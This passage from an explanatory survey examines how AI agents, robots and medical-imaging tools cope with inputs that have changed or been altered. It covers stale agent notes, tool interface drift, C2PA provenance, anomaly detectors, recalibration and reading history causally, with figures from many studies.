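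- **Not checking the outcome.** The agent adapts and then stops too early. One agent moved resources to where they were needed but never checked whether they met the full demand.

Showing the current value worked well in the clinic test, but it mainly addresses the first pattern. An agent that misreads the cause has already noticed that something is wrong and needs to work out why before it acts again.

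### Notes that outlive the facts

Many agents save notes between tasks so that they don't have to work everything out again. This lengthens the gap between reading and acting from minutes to weeks. Suppose an agent repays a friend for dinner through the payment app Venmo. It looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching account, pays, and saves the account for next time. If someone else later takes over the phone number, the note points to a stranger's account.

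The main test in *When Nothing Announces the Change* gives an agent the same task six times, with an unannounced change after the third round. The agent runs on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. The table shows its success rate in the last three rounds across 700 tasks.

| Agent | Nothing changed | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| With notes | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| With notes checked against live data | 80.7% | 70.6% |

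In tasks that required an action such as a payment or a message, the agent with unchecked notes acted on the wrong target after a change in 143 of 849 runs (16.8%). The agent without notes and the agent that checked its notes each did so once. To allow checking, each note lists the facts behind it, such as who owns a phone number, and the software looks these up before the agent reuses the note.

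The test is harsh because every change in it alters the right answer. In the table, unchecked notes raised the success rate by 11 percentage points when nothing changed and lowered it by about 50 when something did. As a rough estimate based on success rates alone, they are worth having only if a relevant change affects fewer than about 18% of repeated tasks. The limit should be much lower for payments, since sending money to a stranger is worse than leaving a task undone.

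Newer and larger models have trouble with this too. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including 17 offered through commercial services, on 352 tasks in 18 simulated settings, such as a cinema's booking system and a course registration office. The agents saved notes on where things were and which rules applied. The researchers made 26 unannounced changes that each left some of the notes valid. For example, a folder might move while the delivery policy stayed the same.

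The first three columns show task scores out of 100. The last column shows how many of the necessary corrections the agent's notes contained after the first task that a change affected.

| Model | Without notes | With notes | With notes, first task after a change | Corrections recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
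| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 30.3 | 17.5% |

Notes were far more useful here than in the Venmo test, partly because the researchers limited how much an agent could look up for each task, so an agent without notes often couldn't rediscover everything. Scores still dropped sharply on the first task after a change, and by the end of that task no model had recorded more than 37.6% of the corrections. Some of the missing corrections aren't the agent's fault, since a single task may not reveal everything that has changed.

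The agents were better at keeping what was still true than at adding what was new. In 487 cases where the notes had been right before the change, about 90% of the still-valid content survived, while the share of new facts in the notes rose from 21% after the first affected task to 65% after the fourth. An agent can also find the moved folder, finish the task and leave the old path in its notes. A test that scores only the task would count this as a success, although the agent would start the next task with the same wrong note.

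An agent with correct notes may still fail to act on them. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents could see the latest value in 55 test episodes but acted on it in only 30. A change can also make a note wrong indirectly. If a user breaks a leg, for instance, a note that they cycle to work is probably out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday scenarios and found that they struggle with these indirect effects and often accept outdated assumptions in users' questions.

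Reasoning again before acting seems to help an agent avoid relying on an outdated note. In a small file-moving task in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), background events locked and unlocked files while the agent worked. When an event made an earlier note wrong, agents that reasoned again before acting followed the event, while those that acted without reasoning at that moment barely adjusted.

In many software projects, people write a file of instructions for coding agents. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines real files that still name a path after a programmer has moved the code. Agents can follow such a file over the code itself, according to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 320 runs with recent agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol.

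### Changed tools and shared code

Developers also change the tools that agents use. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps writing database queries for columns that someone has renamed. A query that still runs but returns the wrong data is more dangerous than one that fails, because a failed query gives the agent an error message to work from.

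The same distinction applies to tool calls, the structured requests that an agent sends to other software. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B with renamed fields, outdated examples and distracting extra tools. A program that checks the form of each call could detect most of the resulting errors. Such a program can't detect the problem described in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), where the call is still valid but an updated tool does something different with it, such as sending data to another destination. The update can arrive after the agent writes the call but before the software runs it. If this happens while the call is waiting for a person's approval, the software carries out a different action from the one the person approved.

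When several agents edit the same code, each agent works on files that earlier agents have altered. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) had agents take turns on a project and showed some of them the history of edits. Agents that saw the history overwrote each other's work more often, although the researchers had expected it to protect earlier work. The transcripts suggest this happened because agents often mistook a predecessor's edits for a failed attempt at their own task, when the edits served a different requirement.

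### Robots in rearranged surroundings

A robot's cameras supply new images as it works, so it should be less likely than an office agent to act on outdated information. In one recorded demonstration from *AIRoA-0* (2026), a robot arm is lowering a green part into a green bin when a person pushes the row of bins aside. The red bin is now under the gripper, but the arm moves over to the green one and drops the part there. This single run doesn't show how often the arm succeeds. *MotorMind* (2026) reports 90% success when someone moved the object or its destination during the task, and 60% when the instruction changed.

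New images don't help if the robot ignores them. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that fails to grasp a bowl and moves its empty gripper to the plate anyway. The software agents that don't check the outcome of an action make much the same mistake.

Researchers need to compare a robot interrupted midway with one that starts in the changed situation to tell whether the change itself or its timing causes a failure. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) criticises an earlier test for omitting this comparison. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) includes it for changed instructions. Two robot control models, π0 and π0.5, handled a new destination in all 10 trials, even with the object already in the gripper. When the new instruction named a different object after the robot had a firm grip on the first, neither model succeeded in any of five trials, although both always succeeded when given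 the new instruction from the start.

The robot's position also affected what it did next. In a further test with π0.5 and another model, DM0.5, the arm resumed from the posture it had reached when the instruction changed. Each model touched the nearer object first in all 40 of its trials, and that object was the right one in only 20.

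## How a system can tell that an input has been altered

Most of the systems described so far had no separate step for checking whether someone had altered their input. Such a step could use records of what people did to the input, an earlier version of it, a detector for traces of alteration, or a score for how unusual the input is.

### Records of operations

Hospitals record operations under standard codes, so a program can look up a patient's past procedures. The codes in Sweden's national patient register are usually right. *Diagnostic accuracy in the Swedish national patient register* reports a median positive predictive value of 97%. The register also misses few bowel operations. *Validating surgical procedure codes for inflammatory bowel disease* found a sensitivity of 94.5%. But the register contained only 9.3% of the biological drug treatments that patients with inflammatory bowel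 disease had received.

Where hospitals keep separate records, an operation at one may be missing at another. Moon, Carlson and colleagues measured this for operations on the uterus and ovaries in *Identifying Information Gaps in Electronic Health Records by Using Natural Language Processing* (2022). They had a reference list of surgical histories for 3,870 women, compiled from the records of many providers in one Minnesota county. Trained readers reviewed only the Mayo Clinic's records for 530 of these women and got the surgical history right for 446. In 59 of the 84 errors, the woman had had an operation but the readers found none in her records. The researchers chose the 530 women to include many with rare combinations of operations, so the error rate for ordinary patients could differ.

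A program that searched the Mayo notes for the same information disagreed with the reference list for 464 of the other 3,340 women. In 143 cases, the Mayo record lacked some or all of the history. In 144, the notes were wrong or inconsistent. About half of these notes described an operation that, according to later notes, had never happened. Others gave the wrong side of the body or confused a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) with a hysteroscopy (a look inside it). The program caused 121 errors, mostly by treating a discussion of surgery as a record that surgery had taken place. Most of the remaining discrepancies came from gaps in the reference list.

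Detecting old operations requires old records. The program's F1 score was 0.13 with only the latest year of notes, compared with 0.76 with the full record, and it needed 14 years of notes to reach 90% of the full-record score.

A wrong record can also make an unaltered input look altered. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, patients who read their own notes found operations listed that they said they had never had, including a gallbladder removal and a gastric bypass.

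A record may also not exist yet when the system scores an image. Ambinder and colleagues searched for keywords in the reports on the same mammograms that Transpara had scored, which works for a study done afterwards. But a tool used before the radiologist has written the report would have to search last year's report or the patient's chart.

### Image headers and commit logs

A medical image file has a header, which describes the patient, the machine and its settings. The standard for these files, DICOM (2026), defines a field that records whether a breast contains an implant. The value should be "YES" even if the radiographer has moved the implant aside for the picture. But DICOM (2024) made the field optional for ordinary mammograms, so a missing value doesn't mean that there is no implant.

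In *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026) checked the field in images from British screening centres. The field was positive in 40.9% of the 7,134 images in which an implant or another medical device caused bright areas. Some of the other 59% are correct, because the group includes devices such as pacemakers, which the field doesn't cover. But they also found that staff used the field inconsistently. A program that relied on it alone would have missed more than half of the images with a bright device.

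A program can look for header errors by comparing the header with the image. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) describes a model trained to match MRI scans with the settings recorded in their headers. When the researchers put large errors into the headers, the match got worse, and the model scored 0.976 to 0.997 at detecting them, where 1 is perfect. Small errors were harder to detect. Scanner settings affect the contrast of the whole image, so this method may not work as well for a missing entry about a small scar.

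In software, the commit log is often more complete than a medical record because the version-control system records each change automatically. But the programmer writes the description, and a description like "minor cleanup" may conceal a security fix. When someone copies a function into another project, the log isn't copied along with it.

### Signed records for photos and documents

Anyone can edit an ordinary header or description. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has published a standard that protects such records with a digital signature. A camera or editing program attaches a manifest, a signed list of statements about how the file was made and edited. In C2PA's example, a newspaper's media desk crops a press photo and darkens its edges, and the new manifest lists both edits and links to the original photo. Software called a validator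 then checks the signature and displays the history.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove the manifest. A file without a manifest may therefore be altered or unaltered. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark, a signal hidden in the picture itself, holds less information but can survive long enough to lead back to a stored copy of the manifest. Neither a manifest nor a watermark helps with an edit that nobody recorded.

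A valid signature doesn't prove that the content is true. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. They also note that C2PA covers text only in files that can hold provenance data, such as PDFs and Office documents. A contract clause pasted into a chat window therefore has no C2PA manifest.

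The signatures themselves have weaknesses. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nikon camera that a user had tricked into signing an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one validator still accepted the signature, another rejected it, and neither reported the revocation.

In another test, the researchers changed the location stored in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The signature stayed valid because C2PA allows a camera to leave some data unprotected for privacy. An unaltered file can also fail the check. One image from an Arizona government pilot program passed in January 2025 but failed a year later.

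Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, is more optimistic about combining manifests with watermarks, but says in its report that offline cameras without secure hardware can't provide high-confidence records. For an AI system that mostly receives honest files, forgery probably matters less than the routine loss of manifests.

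### Comparison with an earlier version

If an earlier version of the input exists, a program can compare the two versions to find what changed. For images, the program first uses image registration, which shifts and stretches one picture until its landmarks match those of the other, and then subtracts one from the other to show what differs. In mammograms, many of the differences have nothing to do with surgery. Goldring and colleagues point out that a mammogram's appearance depends on how far the breast is compressed and on the manufacturer's processing software, which changes over the years.

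A comparison also reveals only changes made between the two versions. The lumpectomy scar at Johns Hopkins was already on the woman's earlier mammograms, so comparing them with the new one would not reveal the surgery. The lack of change still helps a radiologist because it suggests that the scar is harmless.

For text and code, a diff program lists the lines that two versions don't share. For the patched `save_name` function, it would show one added line, the length check. For the altered loan contract, it would show that 90 days had become 30. However, if a programmer reformats a whole file, the diff may contain hundreds of lines that don't affect how the program runs, and a one-line fix is easy to overlook among them.

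A system that has no room for old versions of a file can instead store a content hash, a short code computed from every byte of the file. Changing even one byte almost certainly produces a different hash, but the hash doesn't show what changed. It also changes when someone saves a photo in another format, even if the picture looks the same. Soft hashes avoid this by giving similar pictures similar codes, but Young and colleagues recommend them only for manual investigations, not for high-confidence checks.

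Version numbers are even simpler. The server adds one to a file's number at each save and refuses any change based on an old number. For example, if a manager saves a new free-shipping threshold in an online shop's settings file while an agent is extending the return period in the same file, the server will refuse the agent's change because it is based on the old number.

| Step | What happens | Version on the server |
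|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the file: free shipping from 100, returns within 14 days | 7 |
| 2 | The manager lowers the threshold to 50 and saves | 8 |
| 3 | The agent sends back its copy with 30 days for returns, marked "based on version 7" | 8 |
| 4 | The server compares 7 with 8 and refuses to save the copy | 8 |
| 5 | The agent reads the file again, makes its change and marks it "based on version 8" | 8 |
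| 6 | The numbers match, and the server saves the file | 9 |

Without the check, the agent's copy would have put the threshold back to 100 in step 3, and the manager's change would have disappeared.

The check protects only the file the agent is writing to. In the insurance test described earlier, the agent reads a policy and writes an approval to a claim. If only the policy changes, the claim's version number is still current, and the server would accept the outdated amount. To prevent this, the agent would have to send the version number of every document it relied on. But the server would then also refuse some approvals needlessly, for example when someone had only corrected a spelling mistake in the policy.

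Sometimes the agent's own software makes the change. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves versions of an agent's files and running programs. If the agent makes a mistake, the system restores an earlier version and reverses the agent's changes to supported online services. The agent's context still contains results from the undone steps, which could mislead it, so the system adds a description of the restored version. In system and database administration tasks, managing these versions added 1% to 3% to completion time. Changes that someone else makes to an online service don't pass through this system, so the agent needs another way to detect them.

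### Detectors for traces

Without a record or an earlier version, a system has to look for traces in the input itself. A trace detector takes an image and returns the probability that the image contains, for example, a tube or a clip.

Software that detects tubes and lines on chest X-rays can be very accurate. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) tested Annalise CXR on 2,557 chest X-ray studies. It detected breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous catheters (lines into a large vein) with AUROCs above 0.99. Several of the researchers worked for the manufacturer. Also, the reference labels marked a device as present only if at least one of three radiologists had seen it, so a tube that all three overlooked would count as absent.

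The product was less accurate at judging whether a device was in the right place, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91. It did worse on catheters inserted through the arm, which are thin and hard to see, than on other central lines. It also missed ten badly placed breathing tubes, all in patients who had another device in the gullet. Detecting that a catheter is present matters more for recognising an intervention, but Tang and colleagues didn't report those results separately for each type of catheter. The product could therefore be weak at detecting thin catheters despite the figure of 0.99.

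Results also depend on where the images come from. *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness* (Wongveerasin, Tongdee and Saiviroonporn, 2024) tested models that judge the position of tubes. The models reached an AUROC of 0.967 on public images but did worse on 303 X-rays from the intensive care unit at the researchers' own hospital.

*Artificial intelligence in the detection of non-biological materials* cites a similar pattern for a detector of surgical sponges left in the body.

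| Test images | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phantoms (artificial bodies) | 100% | 0% |
| Composite images | 97.9% | 16.2% |
| Cadavers | 97.7% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary images after surgery | – | 13.4% |

The detector scored perfectly on artificial bodies, but after operations on real patients it raised a false alarm on about one image in seven.

Hidden stratification occurs when a model's average performance conceals a group on which it does badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gives collapsed lungs without a chest drain as one example. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why models that detect collapsed lungs do better for one sex than for the other. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers balanced the test set so that the same proportion of men and women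 had drains. A hospital that compared only men and women would have noticed the gap but not its main cause.

Sorting the X-rays by whether they show a drain would reveal the cause, but only if someone already suspects drains. If nobody knows which trace to look for, software can group images that a model represents in similar ways and search for groups with many errors. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore details that are irrelevant to the label. Grouping a network's representations can't recover a detail that the network has discarded.

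A program can easily find length checks in code, but programmers also write them into new functions, so their presence doesn't show that anyone has repaired the code.

### Scores for unusual inputs

A more general method makes no assumption about the trace. It measures how far an input lies from the training examples. A common score of this kind is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

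Here $z$ is a list of numbers (features) that describes the input $x$, usually taken from inside a neural network. The vector $\mu$ is the average of these features over the training data, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the system finds the distance by counting how many standard deviations each feature is from its average, squaring these numbers, adding them up and taking the square root. It flags any input whose distance exceeds a chosen limit.

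Suppose a detector for code uses two uncorrelated features, the number of lines and the number of memory copies. In the training data, functions average 25 lines, with a standard deviation of 10, and one memory copy, with a standard deviation of 1. The vulnerable `save_name` function has five lines and one copy, so its distance is 2.0. The patched version has six lines and one copy, so its distance is 1.9, which makes it slightly more typical than the vulnerable one.

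A real detector uses many more features but has the same difficulty. A patched function is normal code, and the training data contain many functions with length checks. The score compares the function with the training data, but an alteration is a difference from the function's own earlier version. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* describes a related weakness in medical imaging, where such scores detect stark outliers but are unreliable for subtle differences in how an image was taken, even when these make a model less accurate.

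Scars and clips may be too common in the training data to produce a high anomaly score, for example if one woman in five has had a procedure. A rare camera angle or an uncommon body shape can produce a high score even when nobody has intervened.

A language model can also be asked whether an input looks changed, but to answer, it must find a sign of the change or remember the original. In Thelwall's test, models often took the absence of a retraction notice as a sign that a paper had not been retracted. Similarly, a model that sees only two legs on a bird edited to have three has no reason to report an edit. A model has a better chance when the edit leaves a contradiction. For example, it can point out a leftover "post-op" note in a chart even if it has no record of the edit.

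### How many altered inputs a detector would find

Suppose a hospital uses a trace detector on 1,000 mammograms, of which 21% are altered, as at Johns Hopkins. Suppose also, using invented accuracy figures, that the detector catches 95% of the altered mammograms and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| Examinations | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | about 200 | about 10 | 210 |
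| Unaltered | about 40 | about 750 | 790 |

About five in six flags are correct. If only 1% of the examinations were altered, the same detector would find nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 others, so only about one flag in six would be correct. A detector that works well for mammograms after surgery could therefore give mostly false alarms when used to find a rare kind of edit.

The ten missed examinations may not be a random sample. If the proportions match those at Johns Hopkins, about 108 of the 210 women have had surgery and 102 have only a clip. If the detector finds every clip, all ten misses are among the women who have had surgery, about one in ten of that group.

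If the records list 90% of the procedures, checking them as well would leave only about one of the ten missed examinations undetected, provided the records are as complete for the women the detector misses as for the others. They may be less complete, since a minor operation could be both harder to see in the image and less likely to be recorded. Flagging an examination whenever either source suggests a procedure would also add to the 40 false flags wherever the records list a procedure by mistake.

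### Whether the alteration matters

An input can be correctly flagged as altered even when the alteration doesn't affect the answer. At Johns Hopkins, about 94% of the healthy women with an earlier procedure did not get an elevated score, so the tool usually avoided the most serious kind of false alarm even though it had no information about the procedure. In a software project that is several years old, programmers have probably changed most functions, so a flag for "altered" would be of almost no use to a security reviewer.

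Which changes matter depends on what the user wants to know. If an editor has cropped a press photo of a meeting and darkened its edges, the crop could mislead someone who wants to know who was there, because it may have removed a person. The darker edges probably don't matter for that question, but they could mislead someone judging the time of day. C2PA leaves users to decide which changes matter. According to its *Content Credentials*, C2PA specifications should cover only whether the statements about a file's history belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering, not whether that history is good or bad.

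To decide whether a change matters, a system needs to know more than whether one occurred. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where a picture was edited and, if possible, include thumbnails of the material used to make it. Location is just as important in a mammogram. A lumpectomy in the left breast may explain a distortion at the site of the operation, but it doesn't explain a new mass in the right breast.

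## Using the history of an input to interpret it

An elevated Transpara score is weaker evidence of cancer in a woman who has had breast surgery than in one who has not. Bayes' rule shows by how much. It calculates the positive predictive value (PPV) from the share of women who have cancer ($\pi$), the sensitivity ($s$) and the false positive rate ($f$):

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

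Sensitivity here must be the share of cancers with an elevated score, which was 49.4% without a procedure and 42.9% after surgery. The more familiar figure of about 90% also includes intermediate scores. The table applies the rule to 10,000 women in each group, using the rates that Ambinder and colleagues measured at Johns Hopkins.

| Per 10,000 women | No procedure | Prior surgery |
|---|---|---|
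| Women with cancer | 85 | 79 |
| Cancer and an elevated score | 42 | 34 |
| Women without cancer | 9,915 | 9,921 |
| No cancer but an elevated score | 267 | 589 |
| PPV | 42 of 309 (13.6%) | 34 of 623 (5.5%) |

That is about 7 flagged mammograms per cancer without a procedure and about 18 after surgery.

The ratio $s/f$ measures the strength of the evidence. An elevated score multiplies the odds of cancer by about 18 in a woman who has had no procedure and by about 7 in a woman who has had surgery. The higher false positive rate alone would lower the PPV from 13.6% to 6.7%.

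A hospital can also use the rule to adapt the result to its own patients. Suppose it treats mostly women who have had breast cancer, and new cancers are twice as common among its surgery patients as at Johns Hopkins. A patient with an elevated score would then have a 10.4% chance of cancer, if the tool's sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same.

A history of surgery or a clip hardly changes the meaning of an intermediate score. Among women with such a score, about 1.1% of those with no prior procedure had cancer, compared with 0.9% of those who had had surgery and 1.0% of those with a clip. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score after surgery would therefore be wrong.

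### Recalibrating the score

The simplest way to use an input's history is to leave the model unchanged and recalibrate its output for each group. A hospital collects past scores and outcomes for women who have had surgery, calculates how often women in each score range had cancer, and reports that frequency instead of the raw score. At Johns Hopkins, an elevated score after surgery would be reported as 5.5%. That is still seven times the average for these women, so radiologists shouldn't ignore it.

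Recalibration can't correct the order of scores within a group. If the tool scores a scar higher than a tumour in the same group, the scar will normally still get the higher probability afterwards.

The method also needs many cancers, and the 5.5% is already imprecise because it comes from only nine. Separate figures for implants and lumpectomies would make sense, because the two alter the image in different ways, but each figure would be based on even fewer cancers. The hospital could instead raise the threshold for patients who have had surgery until the false positive rate fell to 2.7%, but it might then miss some of the nine cancers that the tool now scores as elevated. Ambinder and colleagues tested neither option. They suggest that manufacturers train their tools on more altered breasts or have the tools compare each mammogram with earlier ones.

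### Adding earlier images

A scar that has looked the same for three years is probably harmless, and a model with access to the earlier images could learn this. Such a model typically turns each examination into a list of features, combines the lists in date order and predicts from the whole sequence.

Earlier mammograms help models predict who will get breast cancer. In *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms*, the AUROC for predicting cancer within five years rose from 0.71 with one mammogram to 0.78 when the model also used up to four previous years of mammograms. *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.767 for the current examination alone and improvements in most settings when the model also received up to four earlier ones.

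However, predicting risk is a different task from judging a suspicious spot, and neither result shows that earlier images prevent false alarms at scars. Some screening systems still don't use earlier images, including the one described in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025).

Many chest X-ray models use earlier examinations. *CT-ΔBench* (2026) lists several, including BioViL-T and MAIRA-2, and notes that most use the old examination as background for a report on the new one rather than describing what has changed. *CheXGround* (2026) links each anatomical region in the new image to the same region in the old one. *CPVB-RG* (2026) reports better results than the closest comparable model, but that model also receives earlier images, so the comparison doesn't measure how much those images help.

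*Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) describes a model that writes follow-up reports on brain scans, and tests the model with parts of the input removed. The score measures how well the reports capture changes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Current scan, earlier scan and earlier report | 0.236 |
| Current scan and earlier report | 0.226 |
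| Earlier report, no scans | 0.158 |
| Earlier report copied out unchanged | 0.032 |

When the model had the earlier report, adding the earlier scan made little difference, and the difference was not statistically significant. But without the earlier scan, the model reported worsening more readily, and it caught 50.6% of the findings that had got worse, compared with 44.6% with both scans. This is probably because a lesion can look new if the old report described it only briefly. A surgical scar that last year's report didn't mention could also look new.

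A general score for report quality barely changed (0.253 with both scans, 0.246 with none). Developers who rely on such a score could not tell whether their model uses the history, or even the scans.

### Adding a record of treatments

A system can also receive history as a list of dated events. *Intervention-Aware Clinical World Model for Post-Op Outcome Forecasting in Cardiology* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies patients after ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop an irregular rhythm. Its model predicts whether that rhythm will return within 451 days. The model starts from a scan taken before the procedure and a map of the treated points, then updates its prediction with each drug change, repeat procedure or cardioversion (a treatment that restores a normal rhythm) in the first 90 days.

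The model reached an AUROC of 0.756 with these events and 0.623 without them. When the researchers kept the dates but shuffled the events among them, the AUROC was 0.709, so the kind of event mattered as well as the timing. The test included only 91 patients, and the results varied considerably between repetitions.

Part of the gain may also come from a record that reveals the outcome. The irregular rhythm returned in 46 patients, 32 of them within the same 90 days. Doctors use cardioversion when the rhythm is irregular, so a cardioversion on the list may indicate to the model that the irregular rhythm has already returned. That is useful, but it is different from knowing how the treatment changes the outlook.

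More history doesn't always help either. In another 258 patients without a usable map of the ablation, three standard sequence models given scans, events and heart recordings scored 0.549 to 0.555, below the 0.596 of a model given only the heart recordings. Chung and colleagues' model scored 0.713 with the same inputs as the sequence models, so the benefit of history depends heavily on how a model combines the events.

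### Adding the commit that changed a function

For code, the natural history to use is the commit, which contains the changed lines and the programmer's description. The JITVul benchmark links code to commits, but it measures the value of surrounding code, not of the commits. In *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025) took 879 vulnerabilities from PrimeVul and linked each function to the commit that fixed it and the commit that probably introduced the flaw. The models they tested received neither commit, only the function and, in some versions, other functions that call it or that it calls.

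| GPT-4o's input and method | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Function only | 1.0% |
| Function only, asked to reason step by step | 15.0% |
| Agent that looks up related functions | 17.6% |
| Agent that looks up related functions and reasons step by step | 19.1% |

GPT-4o is an old model, and all these scores are below the 25% that random guessing achieves. When the models got a pair wrong, they most often flagged both versions. Yildiz and colleagues report that the models tended to over-analyse the added checks and find problems that weren't there.

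Some systems do read commits. *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that divides the work between agents that examine a change's structure, purpose and possible flaws. This system looks for commits that introduce vulnerabilities, but a detector that wrongly flags patched code needs to recognise commits that remove them.

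The clearest measurement of the benefit comes from bug repair. *HAFixAgent* (Shi, Li et al., 2025) gave an agent the location of the faulty lines and information from the commit that had last changed them. With the strongest of three models, the best way of presenting this history increased the number of repaired bugs by 4.4% on a Java benchmark, from 522 to about 545 of 854, and by 1.1% on a Python benchmark. The weaker models repaired up to 64.3% more bugs.

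Shi and colleagues tried three ways of presenting the history and found that each repaired some bugs that the others missed. Together, the three repaired 684 of the Java bugs, counting a bug as repaired if any of them succeeded. Some of the improvement over 522 may therefore come from having three attempts instead of one.

The agent also had no commit to consult for 28.9% of the Java bugs, because their fixes only added lines and there was no faulty line to trace back. This is less of a problem for a detector that examines a patched function, because the function contains the added check, and the commit that added it is the fix.

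The commit itself may contain little information. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) compares methods that use language models to trace a flaw to the commit that introduced it. The methods did well on Linux, where the message accompanying a fix often names that commit and explains how it introduced the flaw. They did worse on the other three collections, and one method failed on a fix whose entire message was "Fixed #2581".

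The changed lines can be just as uninformative. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes a fix that looks like a routine defensive check unless the reader also knows how other functions use the code.

Neither JITVul nor HAFixAgent measures whether a commit would help a detector recognize that a patched function is no longer vulnerable. A fair test would have to include incomplete fixes whose commit messages falsely suggest that the code is now safe.

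### Letting an agent fetch the history

Developers can let an agent look up what it needs, as Turk did with cancer charts, instead of supplying everything. The agent then has to know what to look for, and current models are often poor at this.

*DYNAMICDX* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) tested five models on 71 consultations built from videos of patients with neurological signs such as tremor. Each model watched the video, asked about the patient's history, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. Their accuracy ranged from 22.5% to 46.5%. It rose to between 73.2% and 93.0% when the researchers gave the models the decisive test results instead of letting them choose tests, which shows that the models were much better at interpreting evidence than at finding it.

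A fixed list of tests worked about as well as the model's own choices. GPT-5.6-luna reached 43.7% when it chose ten tests for each patient, 42.3% with the same ten tests for everyone, and 25.4% with ten random ones. These were medical tests rather than records of earlier interventions, and the charts were partly synthetic. Still, the result suggests a simple design for altered inputs, in which the software always fetches the list of procedures and the most recent images, and the agent chooses what else to fetch.

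### Why history has to be read causally

A model can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct history. For example, doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they treated pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively, and those patients died less often than others. Models trained on the hospital records learned that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care but only 6% with intensive care, and that 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. If doctors give intensive care to everyone with asthma and ordinary care to everyone else, the recorded death rates will be 6% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. A model that predicts a 6% risk for a patient with asthma is right as long as doctors keep giving these patients intensive care. If the hospital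 uses that prediction to decide who can do without intensive care, it will withhold it from the patients who need it most, and their risk will rise to 20%.

Two different probabilities are involved:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 6\%, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\, do(\text{ordinary care})) = 20\%.$$

The $do$ in the second means that someone sets the treatment, regardless of what the doctors would have chosen. We could not estimate the 20% from more records of the same kind, because they include no patient with asthma who received ordinary care. Feng and colleagues call the missing condition positivity, which requires that each treatment have some chance of occurring for every kind of patient history. Strict protocols violate it, for example by always requiring dialysis at a certain blood value.

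Chung and colleagues ran into this limit with their heart patients. They deleted or moved treatments in the records and had the model recalculate the risk. The predicted risk hardly changed for most patients but fell sharply for some at high risk. They warn that these results show how the model responds to its input and don't estimate what would have happened under another treatment. A lower predicted risk after deleting a cardioversion doesn't mean the cardioversion did harm, since doctors give it to patients whose rhythm is already irregular.

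An earlier lumpectomy can change how a mammogram should be interpreted in two opposite ways. A distortion at the site of the operation may be a harmless result of the surgery. But if the surgeon removed a cancer, the woman may also have a higher risk of another one. A model that learns only one average effect of "previous surgery" can't separate these effects, and the average will depend on what share of the operations in its training data were for cancer.

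### What robustness requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system can't cope with a wide enough range of interventions unless it has learned something equivalent to a causal model. The theorem describes the world as a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. An agent observes some of these variables and makes a decision. Utility, the value of the result, depends on the decision and the state of the world.

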